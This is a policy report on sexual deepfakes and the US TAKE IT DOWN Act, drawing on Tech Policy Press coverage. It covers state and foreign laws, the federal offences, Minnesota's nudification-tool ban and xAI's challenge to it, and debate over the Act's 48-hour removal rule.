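# Tech Policy Press on deepfake sexual abuse and the TAKE IT DOWN Act

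## Tech Policy Press, sexual deepfakes and the passage of the Act

A sexual deepfake is a sexual image or video of a real person that someone has made or altered with software. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in the United States on 19 May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish such images without the person's consent and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Tech Policy Press, a nonprofit publication on technology and democracy, has covered the problem since at least 2023 and followed the Act from bill to law. Some of its contributors campaigned for the Act, while others work for groups that wanted it narrowed, and they disagree about whether it will help the people it is meant to protect.

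Several of the terms used in this debate overlap. Nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII) means sexual or nude images of an identifiable person, whether real or fake, shared without that person's consent. A few contributors write NDII, for nonconsensual distribution of intimate images. Image-based sexual abuse is a broader term that also covers making the images and threatening to share them. The Act calls a fabricated or altered intimate image a "digital forgery". Separate, older federal law covers child sexual abuse material (CSAM), meaning sexually explicit imagery of minors.

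### The publication and its contributors

Justin Hendrix and Bryan Jones founded Tech Policy Press and provided most of its initial funding. Foundations including MacArthur, Knight and Ford have since given it grants, which Tech Policy Press' *About us* lists by year. Hendrix is chief executive and editor, and conducts interviews for the podcast. He previously ran NYC Media Lab and spent more than a decade at The Economist, according to his Tech Policy Press profile, *Justin Hendrix*.

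Tech Policy Press labels its articles by type. Its *Contributor guidelines* define an "Analysis" as an evidence-based explanation of a policy debate and a "Perspective" as commentary that presents "a clear opinion" about what should happen. Hendrix's interviews are labeled "Podcast". The publication does not pay contributors, requires them to disclose relevant affiliations and funding, and treats their views as their own. The labels separate reporting from advocacy fairly well, but not perfectly. For example, an Analysis from September 2024 ends with the claim that Americans are "eagerly awaiting legislative action".

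Its author, Kaylee Williams, is a doctoral student at Columbia Journalism School and a research associate at the International Center for Journalists. She studies gender-based violence that involves technology, and her articles include a 2023 comparison of deepfake laws and a report on the Act's passage. Jasmine Mithani covers gender, power and technology for The 19th, a nonprofit newsroom. She reported on image-based sexual abuse for Tech Policy Press as a 2025 fellow, according to the Center for Health Journalism's *Jasmine Mithani*.

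Some of the Act's defenders had worked for its passage. Sunny Gandhi and Adam Billen, vice presidents of Encode, a youth-led nonprofit that works on AI policy, disclosed that Encode had been advocating for the bill. Slade Bond chairs the public policy practice at the law firm Cuneo, Gilbert & LaDuca and was a Justice Department official under President Biden. His Perspective appeared on the day of the House vote under the title *Why Congress Is On Sound Legal Footing To Pass The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (Bond, 2025). Three weeks earlier, members of the House Energy and Commerce Committee had received a memo from him making a similar constitutional case, according to Axios' *Former Biden official works to squash deepfakes bill worries* (2025).

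Becca Branum is deputy director of the Free Expression Project at the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group that had asked the same committee to exclude encrypted services from the bill. Her own Perspective, *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Is US Law* (Branum, 2025), came after the bill had passed and is mainly about how platforms ought to carry it out. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI, researches AI-generated CSAM. Hendrix interviewed her in January 2026, when people were using the chatbot Grok to undress women in photographs.

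### From face swaps to nudify apps

Sexual deepfakes began in 2017, when a small group of anonymous Reddit users started putting the faces of film stars and singers onto the bodies of performers in pornographic videos. Williams (2023) retells this history in *Exploring Legal Approaches to Regulating Nonconsensual Deepfake Pornography*, drawing on the journalist Samantha Cole's reporting. The software needed many photographs of a person's face, and better photographs gave more convincing results, so celebrities were the easiest targets. The same users were soon trading tips for working from fewer pictures to make videos of friends, former classmates and coworkers. Reddit banned the group in 2018, and the practice moved to other sites.

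A nudify app needs only one photograph of a clothed person to produce a fake nude. Most such apps are a simple interface around an open-source image model, usually Stable Diffusion 1.5, as Pfefferkorn explained in the interview *The Policy Implications of Grok's 'Mass Digital Undressing Spree'* (Hendrix, 2026). Gandhi and Billen (2025) point out in *The US Senate's Passage of the TAKE IT DOWN ACT is Progress* that anyone can copy and retrain such a model, so action against one provider leaves countless copies in circulation. They add that many of the apps operate from abroad. In *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, an investigation with Santiago Lakatos, Mantzarlis (2025) put the trade's value at up to $36 million a year.

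The effects on victims are better documented for image-based sexual abuse in general than for deepfakes, as Williams acknowledged in 2023. In that broader research, victims report more post-traumatic stress, depression, anxiety and suicidal thoughts than other people, and some have trouble keeping a job. Pfefferkorn and her colleagues later spoke to victims of nudified images. She told Hendrix that these victims miss school, get worse grades and give up activities they used to enjoy. Many fear that a college, an employer or a new friend will look them up, find the picture and not know whether it is real. Bond adds that victims often censor themselves afterwards.

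People who make sexual deepfakes usually advertise them as fakes, at least where they first appear. Williams (2025) writes in *A “Victory for Survivors” or “Bittersweet News”* that the makers' usual motive is sexual gratification, not deceiving or defaming anyone. This does not comfort the people depicted, and strangers have sent rape and death threats to women whose fakes they took for real. Nina Jankowicz, a disinformation researcher who supported the bill, knew the deepfakes of herself were fake, but in an email that Williams quotes, she recalled how nauseous she felt on the morning she found them.

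### How common they are, and among whom

Williams argued in a 2023 article that public alarm about deepfakes had focused on the wrong problem. When an altered video of House Speaker Nancy Pelosi spread on Facebook in May 2019, news outlets warned about the coming election, and a congressman told a House hearing that the technology could disrupt a presidential campaign. But most deepfakes were pornographic. Williams cited Deeptrace, an Amsterdam research firm, which counted roughly 15,000 deepfake videos on the open internet in 2019, twice as many as the year before. It classed 96 percent of them as pornographic, and all of those showed women.

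The 96 percent figure predates the current image generators and covers videos on public websites, not still images that go round a school by text message. It also measures the share of videos rather than the harm they do, and someone worried about elections could reply that a single well-timed fake of a candidate might matter more than its share suggests. Williams's complaint was that sexual deepfakes were neglected, which could be true even if political deepfakes were also harmful. In May 2023 the United States had no federal law written for sexual deepfakes.

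Political and sexual deepfakes also overlap more than the 2019 debate assumed, because some sexual deepfakes depict politicians. In *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, Shultz (2026) audited 5,872 sitting members of national parliaments in the European Union and linked 138 women and nine men to deepfake pornography, or about one woman in fourteen and one man in five hundred. This seems to strengthen Williams's case, because deepfakes were used sexually even against politicians, and almost all of those affected were women.

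Surveys of the general public give a more confusing picture. In *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*, Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than 16,000 people in ten countries, and 2.2 percent reported being victims. The most recent figure is seven percent, from a study of more than 7,200 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States led by RMIT University in Australia. Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026) reports that this share had experienced at least one form of such abuse since turning 18. The two studies covered different sets of countries, and the newer one counts threats to release an image as well as making or sharing one, so the figures don't show that abuse has tripled.

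In that study, 10.2 percent of men and 3.8 percent of women reported the abuse. The women described worse effects, including fear for their safety, and almost 87 percent of all victims reported at least one effect on their lives. Xinhua's *Australian teens more likely to disclose online sexual harm to AI chatbots* (2026) reports a similar pattern in an Adelaide University survey of almost 2,000 Australians aged 16 to 18. Girls suffered more online sexual victimisation overall, but boys were significantly more likely to be targets when AI was involved. Yet the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes AI-generated NCII as overwhelmingly targeting women and girls.

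The difference in method probably explains part of the conflict. Shultz and Deeptrace looked for published material, whereas a survey records what people know about and will admit to. A woman will answer no if a coworker made a fake of her and kept it on his phone without her knowledge. The sample also matters. PsyPost's *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* describes what appears to be the same data, from an online survey of 7,231 people in the same three countries who were recruited by a market research company. These differences don't fully explain a gap of more than two to one. Williams's 2023 phrase "almost always women" still holds for what researchers find in public, but it is no longer a safe claim about everyone who experiences the abuse.

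In *New research finds teens are making sexual deepfakes of people they know*, Fowler reports on a nationally representative survey of 1,314 American teenagers aged 13 to 17. Forty-four percent had seen fake nudes or other sexualised AI imagery, and nearly one in five had made such imagery or knew someone who had.

### The 2024 poll

Tech Policy Press commissioned a poll while the bill was before Congress. YouGov questioned 1,136 registered US voters from 11 to 13 September 2024, and *Poll* (Williams, 2024) reports the results. On the second day of polling, the White House announced that Adobe, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies had voluntarily promised to curb sexual deepfakes. Williams presented the poll as evidence that the public wanted more than voluntary promises.

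YouGov asked whether social media platforms should have to remove the material immediately once someone reports it, and tried two wordings on different respondents:

| Wording | Yes | Not sure | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| "nonconsensual AI-generated intimate imagery" | 77% | 19% | 5% |
| "sexually explicit digital forgeries" | 87% | 9% | under 5% |

The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, a victims' advocacy group, recommends the second phrase for use in law. Opposition was nearly the same for both phrases. The extra ten points of support came from people who would otherwise have been unsure, perhaps because the word "forgeries" makes it immediately clear that something is wrong with the picture. If YouGov split the sample about evenly, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than four or five points, so the wording very likely had an effect.

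Voters also favoured holding platforms legally accountable for failing to remove forgeries after notice. Sixty-one percent strongly agreed, about a quarter somewhat agreed and 7 percent disagreed. They were less sure about punishing individuals: 56 percent said people who "create or share" the imagery should face criminal penalties, 15 percent said they should not and nearly a third did not know. Women were slightly more supportive than men on every measure. But 14 percent of men personally knew of an incident among their friends, colleagues, children or local community, compared with 8 percent of women.

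That last question measures awareness, and its answers don't give a rate of abuse because several people can know of the same incident and a victim may tell no one. Gandhi and Billen correctly wrote that one voter in ten was "personally aware" of a case, but they placed the result among figures meant to show the scale of the problem.

The poll is good evidence that voters wanted platforms to remove these images, since the majority was large under either wording. It is much weaker evidence that they supported the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Williams concluded that Americans "largely support these measures", meaning this bill and the DEFIANCE Act, a separate proposal to let victims sue. But the questions she reports don't name either bill or mention the risk of false reports, which worried the bill's critics. The question on criminal penalties also covers creating an image, which the Act does not punish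 unless someone publishes it or threatens to. People's views also depend on details that a one-line question leaves out. Henry, Beard and Given (2026), in *‘It’s still abuse’*, put short scenarios to 7,231 people and found strong condemnation and low familiarity with the technology. Judgments varied with who the target was and how the image was used.

### From bill to law

Senators Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced the bill in June 2024. Gandhi and Billen recount that Senator Cory Booker of New Jersey at first blocked it on the Senate floor, then endorsed it after amendments in November that, among other changes, replaced "deepfake" with "digital forgery" and lowered the penalties for such forgeries. The Senate passed it unanimously that year. *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Is Poised To Become Law* (Mithani, 2025) reports that the bill went into a large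 government spending package in December, but congressional leaders removed it after Elon Musk campaigned against the whole package on X.

The new Congress started over, and the Senate passed the bill unanimously on 13 February 2025. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it by 49 votes to 1 on 8 April. The full House passed it by 409 to 2 on 28 April, according to Inside Privacy's *U.S. Congress Passes Bill Establishing Notice and Takedown Regime*. President Trump signed it on 19 May. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) explains that the criminal provisions took effect at once, while platforms had a year to prepare. The platforms' duties began on 19 May 2026, according to *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, a compliance guide from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

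Section 2 of the Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish or threaten to publish an intimate image of an identifiable person, whether authentic or forged, under certain conditions. These conditions differ for adults and minors. Section 3 requires covered platforms, chiefly websites and apps that host users' content, to remove a reported image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces Section 3.

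Both parts apply alongside Section 230, the US law that protects online services from most liability for what their users post, but not from federal criminal law.

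## State laws and the federal crime of sharing intimate images

California and Virginia passed laws on sexual deepfakes in 2019, six years before Congress did, and the two laws had little in common. Legislators drafting such a law must decide whether it covers only video or also photographs and sound, and whether a fake has to look real. They can ban making a fake or only sharing it. They can also include an intent requirement, which makes sharing an offence only if the sharer meant to harm, harass or coerce the person shown. The law may provide for prosecution or a lawsuit. A prosecution can end in prison but depends on a prosecutor taking the case, while a victim can bring a lawsuit herself and needs less proof, but it costs her money.

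### Four early laws compared

In her 2023 article, Williams compared four laws from places that generally protect free speech. California's AB 602 lets victims sue anyone who shares a sexual deepfake and "knows or reasonably should have known" that the person shown did not consent. Williams objected that nobody goes to jail under it and that a sharer could plead ignorance. The second objection seems overstated, because the words "reasonably should have known" are meant to defeat that plea. Makers also usually advertise sexual deepfakes as fakes, so a sharer would struggle to explain why he thought the woman had agreed.

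Virginia's HB 2678 extended the state's criminal law on revenge porn to "falsely created" images. Sharing one can bring up to 12 months in jail, but only if the sharer intended to "coerce, harass, or intimidate" the person shown. Williams thought this requirement made the law useless in many cases, perhaps most, because the usual motive is sexual gratification and the victim often doesn't know about the image. A defendant could say that he shared the image out of "admiration".

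The UK's Online Safety Bill, then before the House of Lords, had no intent requirement but, like the two American laws, did not apply to someone who made a fake without sharing it. Williams preferred South Korea's 2020 law, which she said covered both making and sharing fakes, whatever the motive, and carried up to five years in prison for distribution. South Korea passed it after the "Nth room" case, in which Telegram users abused hundreds of women and dozens of minors.

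Williams drew three recommendations from the Korean law: ban making as well as sharing, don't require malicious intent, and provide for imprisonment. She wrote that a law lacking any one of these would be "essentially useless" to victims. That goes too far, because damages under AB 602 help the victims who win them. The ban on making is the hardest of the three to defend under the First Amendment, since it covers what people do in private, and Williams suspected that California left it out for that reason. She still called the omission "a devastating oversight". She gave the example of a coworker or neighbour who makes several fakes for his own entertainment. A victim who finds out has no claim in California until he shares them.

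Suppose that this coworker makes one realistic fake nude and says he did it because he admires her. On Williams's account of the laws, the result would be:

| Law | He keeps the image | He posts it on a forum |
|---|---|---|
| California, AB 602 | She has no claim | She can sue him, whatever his motive |
| Virginia, HB 2678 | No offence | An offence only if the prosecutor proves he meant to coerce, harass or intimidate her |
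| South Korea, 2020 law | An offence | An offence, with up to five years in prison |

Her reading of the Korean law was a little generous, because the 2020 text punished making a fake only if the maker meant to distribute it. South Korea's legislature removed that condition in 2024 and made it a crime to possess or watch such material. At least two of the other laws have changed too. The UK bill became the Online Safety Act in October 2023, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added an offence of creating a fake intimate image of an adult. In 2024, California criminalized some sharing of realistic fakes that causes the victim serious emotional distress.

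### Definitions and intent across the states

By September 2024, 21 states had a criminal or civil law against distributing sexual deepfakes of adults, according to a count by the advocacy group Public Citizen. Williams (2024), in *US States Struggle to Define "Deepfakes" and Related Terms*, compared the wording of these laws and found that a victim's rights could depend on it. Texas defined a deepfake as "a video, created with the intent to deceive". This definition excludes nudified photographs, and someone who labels his video as fake can argue that he did not mean to deceive anyone. Minnesota's definition included photographs, other electronic images and sound recordings. Williams wrote that if someone had turned a woman's Instagram picture into a fake nude, she would probably have had a claim in California but not in Texas.

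California and Minnesota also required the fake to be realistic enough to fool a reasonable person. This requirement protects obvious parody, but Williams pointed out that it may also exclude crude or clearly labelled fakes, which can still humiliate the person shown.

She considered intent the most significant difference between the state laws, apart from their definitions. A minority of states, including Washington and Iowa, had made publication a crime in every instance. Georgia's law applied only when the post harassed the victim or caused her financial loss, and served no legitimate purpose for her. Hawaii's applied only when the person publishing the image intended to "harm substantially" the victim's health, career, reputation or relationships, among other things, or acted in revenge. Legislators add these conditions to limit the effect on free speech. The admiring coworker would be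 guilty in Washington but would have a defence in Hawaii.

By April 2025 about half the states had laws on synthetic intimate images, and every state except South Carolina banned sharing real ones without consent, Mithani reported. Mithani's count of laws on synthetic images and Public Citizen's count of 21 both exclude laws on election deepfakes, so they aren't comparable with totals for all "deepfake laws". Levy and Ortutay (2026) report in *xAI sues Minnesota over law banning AI ‘nudification’ tech* that a court blocked California's election deepfake law on free speech grounds, while Minnesota's had so far survived a challenge by Elon Musk's company.

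### What the federal crime covers

The TAKE IT DOWN Act created seven federal offences, according to the Congressional Research Service. Four concern publishing an image (real or fake, of an adult or a minor) and three concern threatening to publish one. In every case the image must be an "intimate visual depiction", a term the Act takes from a 2022 law that lets victims sue. That law's definition includes uncovered genitals, the pubic area, the anus, a female nipple after puberty, sexual fluids on or from a person's body, and sexually explicit conduct. It does not include an edit that puts a clothed woman into a bikini.

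Under the Act, an image is a digital forgery only if a reasonable person viewing it as a whole would find it indistinguishable from an authentic one. Williams's concern about crude and labelled fakes therefore applies to the federal crime too.

For an image of an adult, a prosecutor has to prove each of the following beyond a reasonable doubt:

- The defendant knowingly published it through an online service.
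- He intended to cause harm, or the publication did cause harm, which can be psychological, financial or reputational.
- If the image is a forgery, the person shown did not consent to its publication. If it is real, the defendant knew or should have known that she reasonably expected privacy when someone took or obtained it.
- She had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting.
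- What it shows is not a matter of public concern.

The offences involving minors have no consent or public-concern conditions. The prosecutor has to prove that the defendant knowingly published the image and that he meant either to "abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor" or to arouse or gratify anyone's sexual desire. A defendant who says he shared an image of a 16-year-old girl out of admiration therefore risks helping to prove sexual intent. But the prosecutor cannot rely on harm in place of intent, as he can when the victim is an adult, so a boy who says he shared a fake of a classmate as a joke might have a better argument than if she were an adult. A jury could still decide that he meant the joke to humiliate her.

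Publishing an image of an adult carries up to two years in prison, and an image of a minor up to three. Threatening to publish a real image carries the same maximum sentences. Threatening to publish a forgery carries up to 18 months if the person shown is an adult and up to 30 months if a minor. The law exempts good-faith reports to the police and sharing for legitimate medical, scientific or educational purposes, and people may publish images of themselves.

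The Act does not define "publish". According to the Congressional Research Service, sending an image to one other person by email or direct message might not count under the word's ordinary meaning. But at least one federal court, in a case about Twitter's direct messages, has read publishing more broadly under a different part of the same communications law. If a court finds the word ambiguous, it may apply the "rule of lenity" and resolve the doubt in the defendant's favour.

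### Whether it closes the gaps

Gandhi and Billen argued before the Act passed that existing laws failed victims in several ways. Most state revenge porn laws predated AI images. Victims had struggled to persuade courts to apply laws that didn't mention fakes, and many lawyers advised them not to try. Federal CSAM law covered only "sexually explicit" images of minors, which could exclude images that showed only nudity. A victim often lives in a different state from the person who abused her, which makes state penalties hard to enforce.

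As written, the Act supports them on all of these points. It expressly names forgeries, covers a nude image of a minor that someone publishes to humiliate her, and applies nationwide. They also praised its penalties as more proportionate than those in Florida, where prosecutors had charged two boys aged 13 and 14 with felonies under a law that punished fakes more severely than real images. Gandhi and Billen wrote that the federal penalties would depend partly on whether an image was authentic. In the Act as passed, authenticity affects the maximum penalty only for threats, not for publishing an image.

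Susanna Gibson, who founded the nonprofit My Own Image to campaign for stronger laws, doubts that the federal crime will help many victims. Someone leaked recordings of her to a major newspaper, and she told Mithani that she could not take action against that person under federal law or the law of her home state, Virginia. She has met many women who could not pursue cases because of intent requirements or other wording in the law. She objects that the Act limits what counts as explicit and requires proof of harm or intent to harm. Her organisation's model state law covers cases without any intent to harm.

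The Act requires less of prosecutors than Virginia's law does, because they can prove harm instead of intent. If the admiring coworker posts his fake and the woman is distressed when she finds it, his motive is no defence. Gibson's objection still holds only for the burden this puts on the victim. She may have to describe her distress in court and face a defence lawyer's questions about whether this image caused it, which is especially hard if other people had already posted similar ones. Under a rule based on consent alone, like Washington's, she would not have to do this.

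Gandhi and Billen defended the harm-or-intent rule as a way to keep the law narrow enough to survive a First Amendment challenge. They said it also protects innocent people, such as someone who receives an image and sends it to a friend to ask for support. But if forwarding the image harms the woman shown, the sender can still commit the adult offence despite good intentions. A better defence would be that a message to one friend is not publication. Because prosecutors can prove harm instead of intent, the rule answers much of Gibson's objection but protects innocent people less than Gandhi and Billen suggested.

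### The right to sue

None of this gives victims a new right to sue. The 2022 law allows them to seek damages or a court order in federal court when someone shares their intimate images, but it does not mention digital images created or altered by software. The Congressional Research Service says it is unsettled whether the law covers these. One argument that it does not is that Congress created separate offences for "intimate visual depictions" and "digital forgeries" in 2025, which suggests that it saw them as different things. However, the TAKE IT DOWN Act defines a digital forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction, so the 2022 law may cover both. This second reading seems more natural. The question also affects the Act's removal rule, which mentions only intimate visual depictions.

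The DEFIANCE Act, proposed by Senators Dick Durbin and Lindsey Graham, would amend the 2022 law to expressly let victims sue over AI-generated images. Encode campaigned for both this bill and the TAKE IT DOWN Act. CDT also supported the DEFIANCE Act, though it wanted the TAKE IT DOWN Act narrowed. A right to sue would help most where prosecutors have no time for a case, which Gibson expected to happen often. It would help less where the victim cannot find out who made the image or where that person has no money.

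The Senate unanimously passed the bill in July 2024, after Senator Cynthia Lummis dropped an objection, but it did not become law before that Congress ended. The Senate unanimously passed a new version in January 2026 and sent it to the House.

### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

The laws described so far apply to people who make or share an image. In May 2026 Minnesota became the first state to ban the tools themselves. The Minnesota Legislature's *CHAPTER 72--H.F.No. 1606* prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other service from letting a user "nudify" a picture. To nudify means to alter or generate an image of an identifiable person to show an intimate part the original did not show, realistically enough that a reasonable person would believe the part is that person's. A tool is exempt if using it to nudify a picture takes real technical or artistic skill. Victims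 can sue for up to three times their actual damages, plus punitive damages. The state can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, so ten images made by one user could cost a company $5 million.

The law has no intent requirement, and a company is liable even if it did not know what the user was doing. Texas had passed a milder law in 2025. According to Levy and Ortutay, it makes the owner of a website or app liable if the owner knew that the person shown had not consented, or if the owner failed to take the image down promptly after being told. California has also legislated against the operators of nudification services, according to MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology*.

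Three women testified for the bill. The same man, a friend they had trusted, had targeted all three and made fakes of more than 80 women. One of them, Megan Hurley, missed two months of work and went into debt while she tried to recover and helped find and notify the other victims. Only one legislator across both chambers voted against the bill.

xAI, the Musk company that makes the chatbot Grok, sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect. It accepted that Minnesota may act against the distribution of fake nudes without consent. Its complaint was that the law bans a great deal of lawful expression as well. The law makes no exception for people who consent or who edit pictures of themselves, and none for companies that try in good faith to block such images. It also has no exception for political, artistic or medical uses. "Intimate part" has the meaning used in Minnesota's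 sexual assault law, which includes the buttocks, inner thigh and breast, so the ban can reach body parts that people routinely show at a beach. xAI gave the example of a satirical picture of a male politician as a shirtless strongman.

In its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the Minnesota Attorney General's Office replied that the law regulates what a tool can do and leaves expression alone. People may still make satire by other means, such as Photoshop, and a consenting adult who wants a nude picture can take one. The ban also doesn't cover satire that nobody would take for real. The office argued that laws on sharing come too late because the harm occurs when the tool makes the image. More than half of victims don't know who targeted them, and many images are hard to find. The office also cited xAI's own figures against it, noting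 that in 2026 the company had suspended 50,000 accounts and made more than 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children while the existing laws were in force.

If the courts accept that Minnesota's law regulates tools, the state has to show only that the ban does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. If they decide that it restricts images because of their content, the state must show that no less restrictive law would work as well, which is much harder. The Texas law would then weaken Minnesota's case, because it also targets operators but only those who know about the abuse or ignore a complaint. Minnesota's answer on consent is weak too. It concedes that the ban covers consensual images and says only that people can get similar ones another way. The state argues more convincingly that a law on sharing does nothing about a coworker who makes fakes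 and keeps them on his phone.

No court has yet ruled on these arguments. Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law on 4 September, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. He found that the balance of harms and the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State", according to *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (AI Challenge Watch) notes that he did not discuss whether the law was likely to be constitutional. xAI appealed the same day.

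On 2 October, the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, put the law on hold while the case continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) reports that the court's one-sentence order gave no reasons.

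## The 48-hour removal rule and the dispute over free speech

For many victims, the most urgent need is to get the picture off a website, which criminal charges, lawsuits and bans on nudify apps do not do. Adam Billen of Encode told Mithani that young victims often put removal first. He said speed matters because an image soon spreads to other platforms, and removing it then becomes "whack-a-mole". Congress wrote Section 3 of the TAKE IT DOWN Act to meet this need, and it is the part of the Act that free speech groups most wanted to change.

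### How a request works

The person shown in an image can ask a platform to remove it, or someone she has authorised can ask for her. She does this in writing, through a process that the platform must set up and explain in plain language. Under the Act's text, her request has to include:

- a physical or electronic signature, hers or her representative's
- enough information for the platform to find the image
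- a brief statement that she believes in good faith that the image is not consensual, with any relevant information that would help the platform decide whether she consented to its publication
- contact details

She does not have to swear to any of this or prove who she is.

The 48 hours start when the platform receives a valid request, but the Act does not define "valid". Presumably the request must contain these items and concern an intimate image that someone published without the person's consent. The platform has to judge that within the 48 hours. In the same period it must remove the image and make "reasonable efforts" to find and remove "any known identical copies". *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online*, a June 2026 guide from the law firm Orrick, notes that it is still unclear what counts as reasonable. The law professor Jess Miers argues in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* that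 platforms will have to scan their systems for duplicates. But the word "known" suggests a lighter duty, and "identical" seems to leave out a cropped copy.

The Act shields a platform from liability for removing an image in good faith when the circumstances made its publication look unlawful, even if the image turns out to be lawful. The Act sets no penalty for a false removal request. It also gives the person who posted the image no right to an explanation or an appeal, though a platform may offer both.

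### A real request and a false one

Suppose the admiring coworker posts his fake nude of the woman on a public forum. On Monday at 9 a.m. she sends the forum a link to the post, signs her name, writes that she never posed for the picture and gives her email address. The forum has until 9 a.m. on Wednesday to remove the post. Removing it takes almost no effort, while ignoring her could lead to legal action by the FTC. So even a moderator who barely reads the request will make the right decision and remove the post, assuming the rule covers forgeries, as it probably does.

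If the picture is on three other sites, she has to send a request to each one. Eric Goldman, a law professor who added comments to Miers's article, points out that the Act has no rule about repeat offenders. The coworker could upload the same file again after each removal, and the forum could wait each time for her to complain.

Now suppose an adult performer lawfully posts a nude photograph of herself on the same forum. An anti-pornography campaigner finds it and files a request in her name, with an invented signature and a new email address. To the forum, this request looks just like the first one. According to Goldman, the moderator would have 48 hours to determine whether anyone in the picture is identifiable, whether she is the person complaining, whether the picture is intimate, whether she consented, and whether the First Amendment protects it. Removing the picture without answering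 these questions is much easier. The performer may find out only when she notices it is gone.

The forum could lawfully refuse, because the campaigner had no authority to file. The FTC can act only on a failure to "reasonably comply", so a platform that messaged the account holder and got a convincing answer would have a good defence. Careful platforms therefore have more room to refuse requests than critics usually acknowledge. But the forum still risks more by refusing than by removing, since it may face a federal agency if it wrongly refuses a victim, and only an annoyed user if it wrongly removes a photograph. A site that earns money from performers has a commercial reason to check requests, but most forums don't.

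### The comparison with copyright

Platforms have dealt with a similar system since 1998 under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which lets copyright owners demand the removal of infringing material. Goldman thinks the DMCA works badly and that Congress has now produced something worse. The main differences are these:

| | DMCA | TAKE IT DOWN Act |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Promptly, with no fixed period | 48 hours |
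| Sworn statement | The sender declares under penalty of perjury that he may act for the owner | None |
| Copies | No duty to look for them | Reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies |
| False notices | The platform or the uploader can sue the sender | No penalty |
| The uploader's side | A counter-notice can get the material restored | No procedure |
| Ignoring a valid notice | The platform loses its protection against copyright claims | The FTC can take action |

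Miers and Goldman add that the DMCA requires a more precise description of where the material is. The difference is smaller than they suggest, because both laws require information "reasonably sufficient" to locate it.

The safeguards in the DMCA have not prevented abuse. Goldman knows of no perjury prosecution for a false notice and calls the right to sue senders "a complete failure". Techdirt's *Someone Filed a Bogus DMCA Notice to Kill a Story* (2026) describes a false copyright claim that briefly took down an article about a search marketing firm. Butler (2026), in *Forget smear campaigns. Politicians now use copyright law to scrub the truth*, accuses politicians of using such notices to remove critical news from search results. Van der Sar's *Copyright-Strike-for-Hire* describes a lawsuit between two Miami sellers of dog photograph books. One accuses the other of hiring a contractor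 who sent Meta takedown notices in the accuser's own name. The contractor allegedly offered to withdraw the notices if the accuser took its pages offline for 30 hours, so that he could collect his fee.

If people do this over dog books, some will surely try it under a law that has no penalty. The same record suggests that copying the DMCA's perjury clause would not have helped much. The lack of an appeal matters more, because an appeal would let the performer get her photograph back. The Regulatory Review's *The Promise and Limits of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* suggests that Congress may have left out a counter-notice on purpose, to spare victims further harm. This is a serious reason, because under the DMCA a platform can restore the material after a counter-notice unless the complainant goes to court. A similar rule would let the coworker force the woman to sue him to keep the image down. Congress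 could have avoided this and still given the performer a remedy by having the platform review the removal while the image stayed offline.

Copyright law also supplies some of the best evidence for a removal rule, because it shows that platforms respond to legal duties. Mithani cites research from October 2024 which found that X removed intimate images when a request invoked copyright but not when the images were reported as nonconsensual. But copyright usually belongs to whoever took the photograph, so it is of little use to someone whose coworker made a fake of her.

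### What the critics feared

*Free Speech Advocates Express Concerns* (Williams, 2025) reported, when the bill passed the Senate, on a letter from CDT, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the Freedom of the Press Foundation and others. The groups objected that the removal rule had no exceptions for commercial pornography or matters of public concern. They called the bill "likely unconstitutional" and predicted that the 48-hour limit would push platforms towards automated filters, which also catch lawful images. Joe Mullin of EFF wrote that the bill lacked both the DMCA's provision against abuse and its protection for services that comply. He was right about the abuse provision but overstated the lack of protection, because the Act shields platforms that remove images in good faith.

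Williams worried more broadly that conservatives would use the law against sex education and material about LGBTQ people. Senator Cruz's list of 102 supporters included several groups that oppose pornography altogether, alongside Meta, Google and victims' advocates. Most sex education shows nothing that the Act's definition covers. Miers gives the harder case of a shirtless transgender person talking about chest surgery, which a hostile complainant could plausibly report.

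Mary Anne Franks's opposition is harder to attribute to indifference towards victims. She is president of the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, the victims' advocacy group, and first drafted a model federal law against this abuse in 2013. Williams reported in May that Franks was pleased to see much of her language in the criminal provisions. But Franks called the removal rule a "poison pill" that would probably hurt victims more than it helped them. For example, false requests could take up the time moderators need for real ones. Her view seems too strong as a general prediction, because the rule gives someone like the woman in the example a deadline she can enforce through the FTC, when previously she could only ask for removal.

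Jason Kelley of EFF feared that politicians, including President Trump, would use the law to make platforms remove speech they disliked. In his address to a joint session of Congress on 4 March 2025, Trump praised the bill and said, "I'm going to use that bill for myself too, if you don't mind". He added that nobody was treated worse online than he was.

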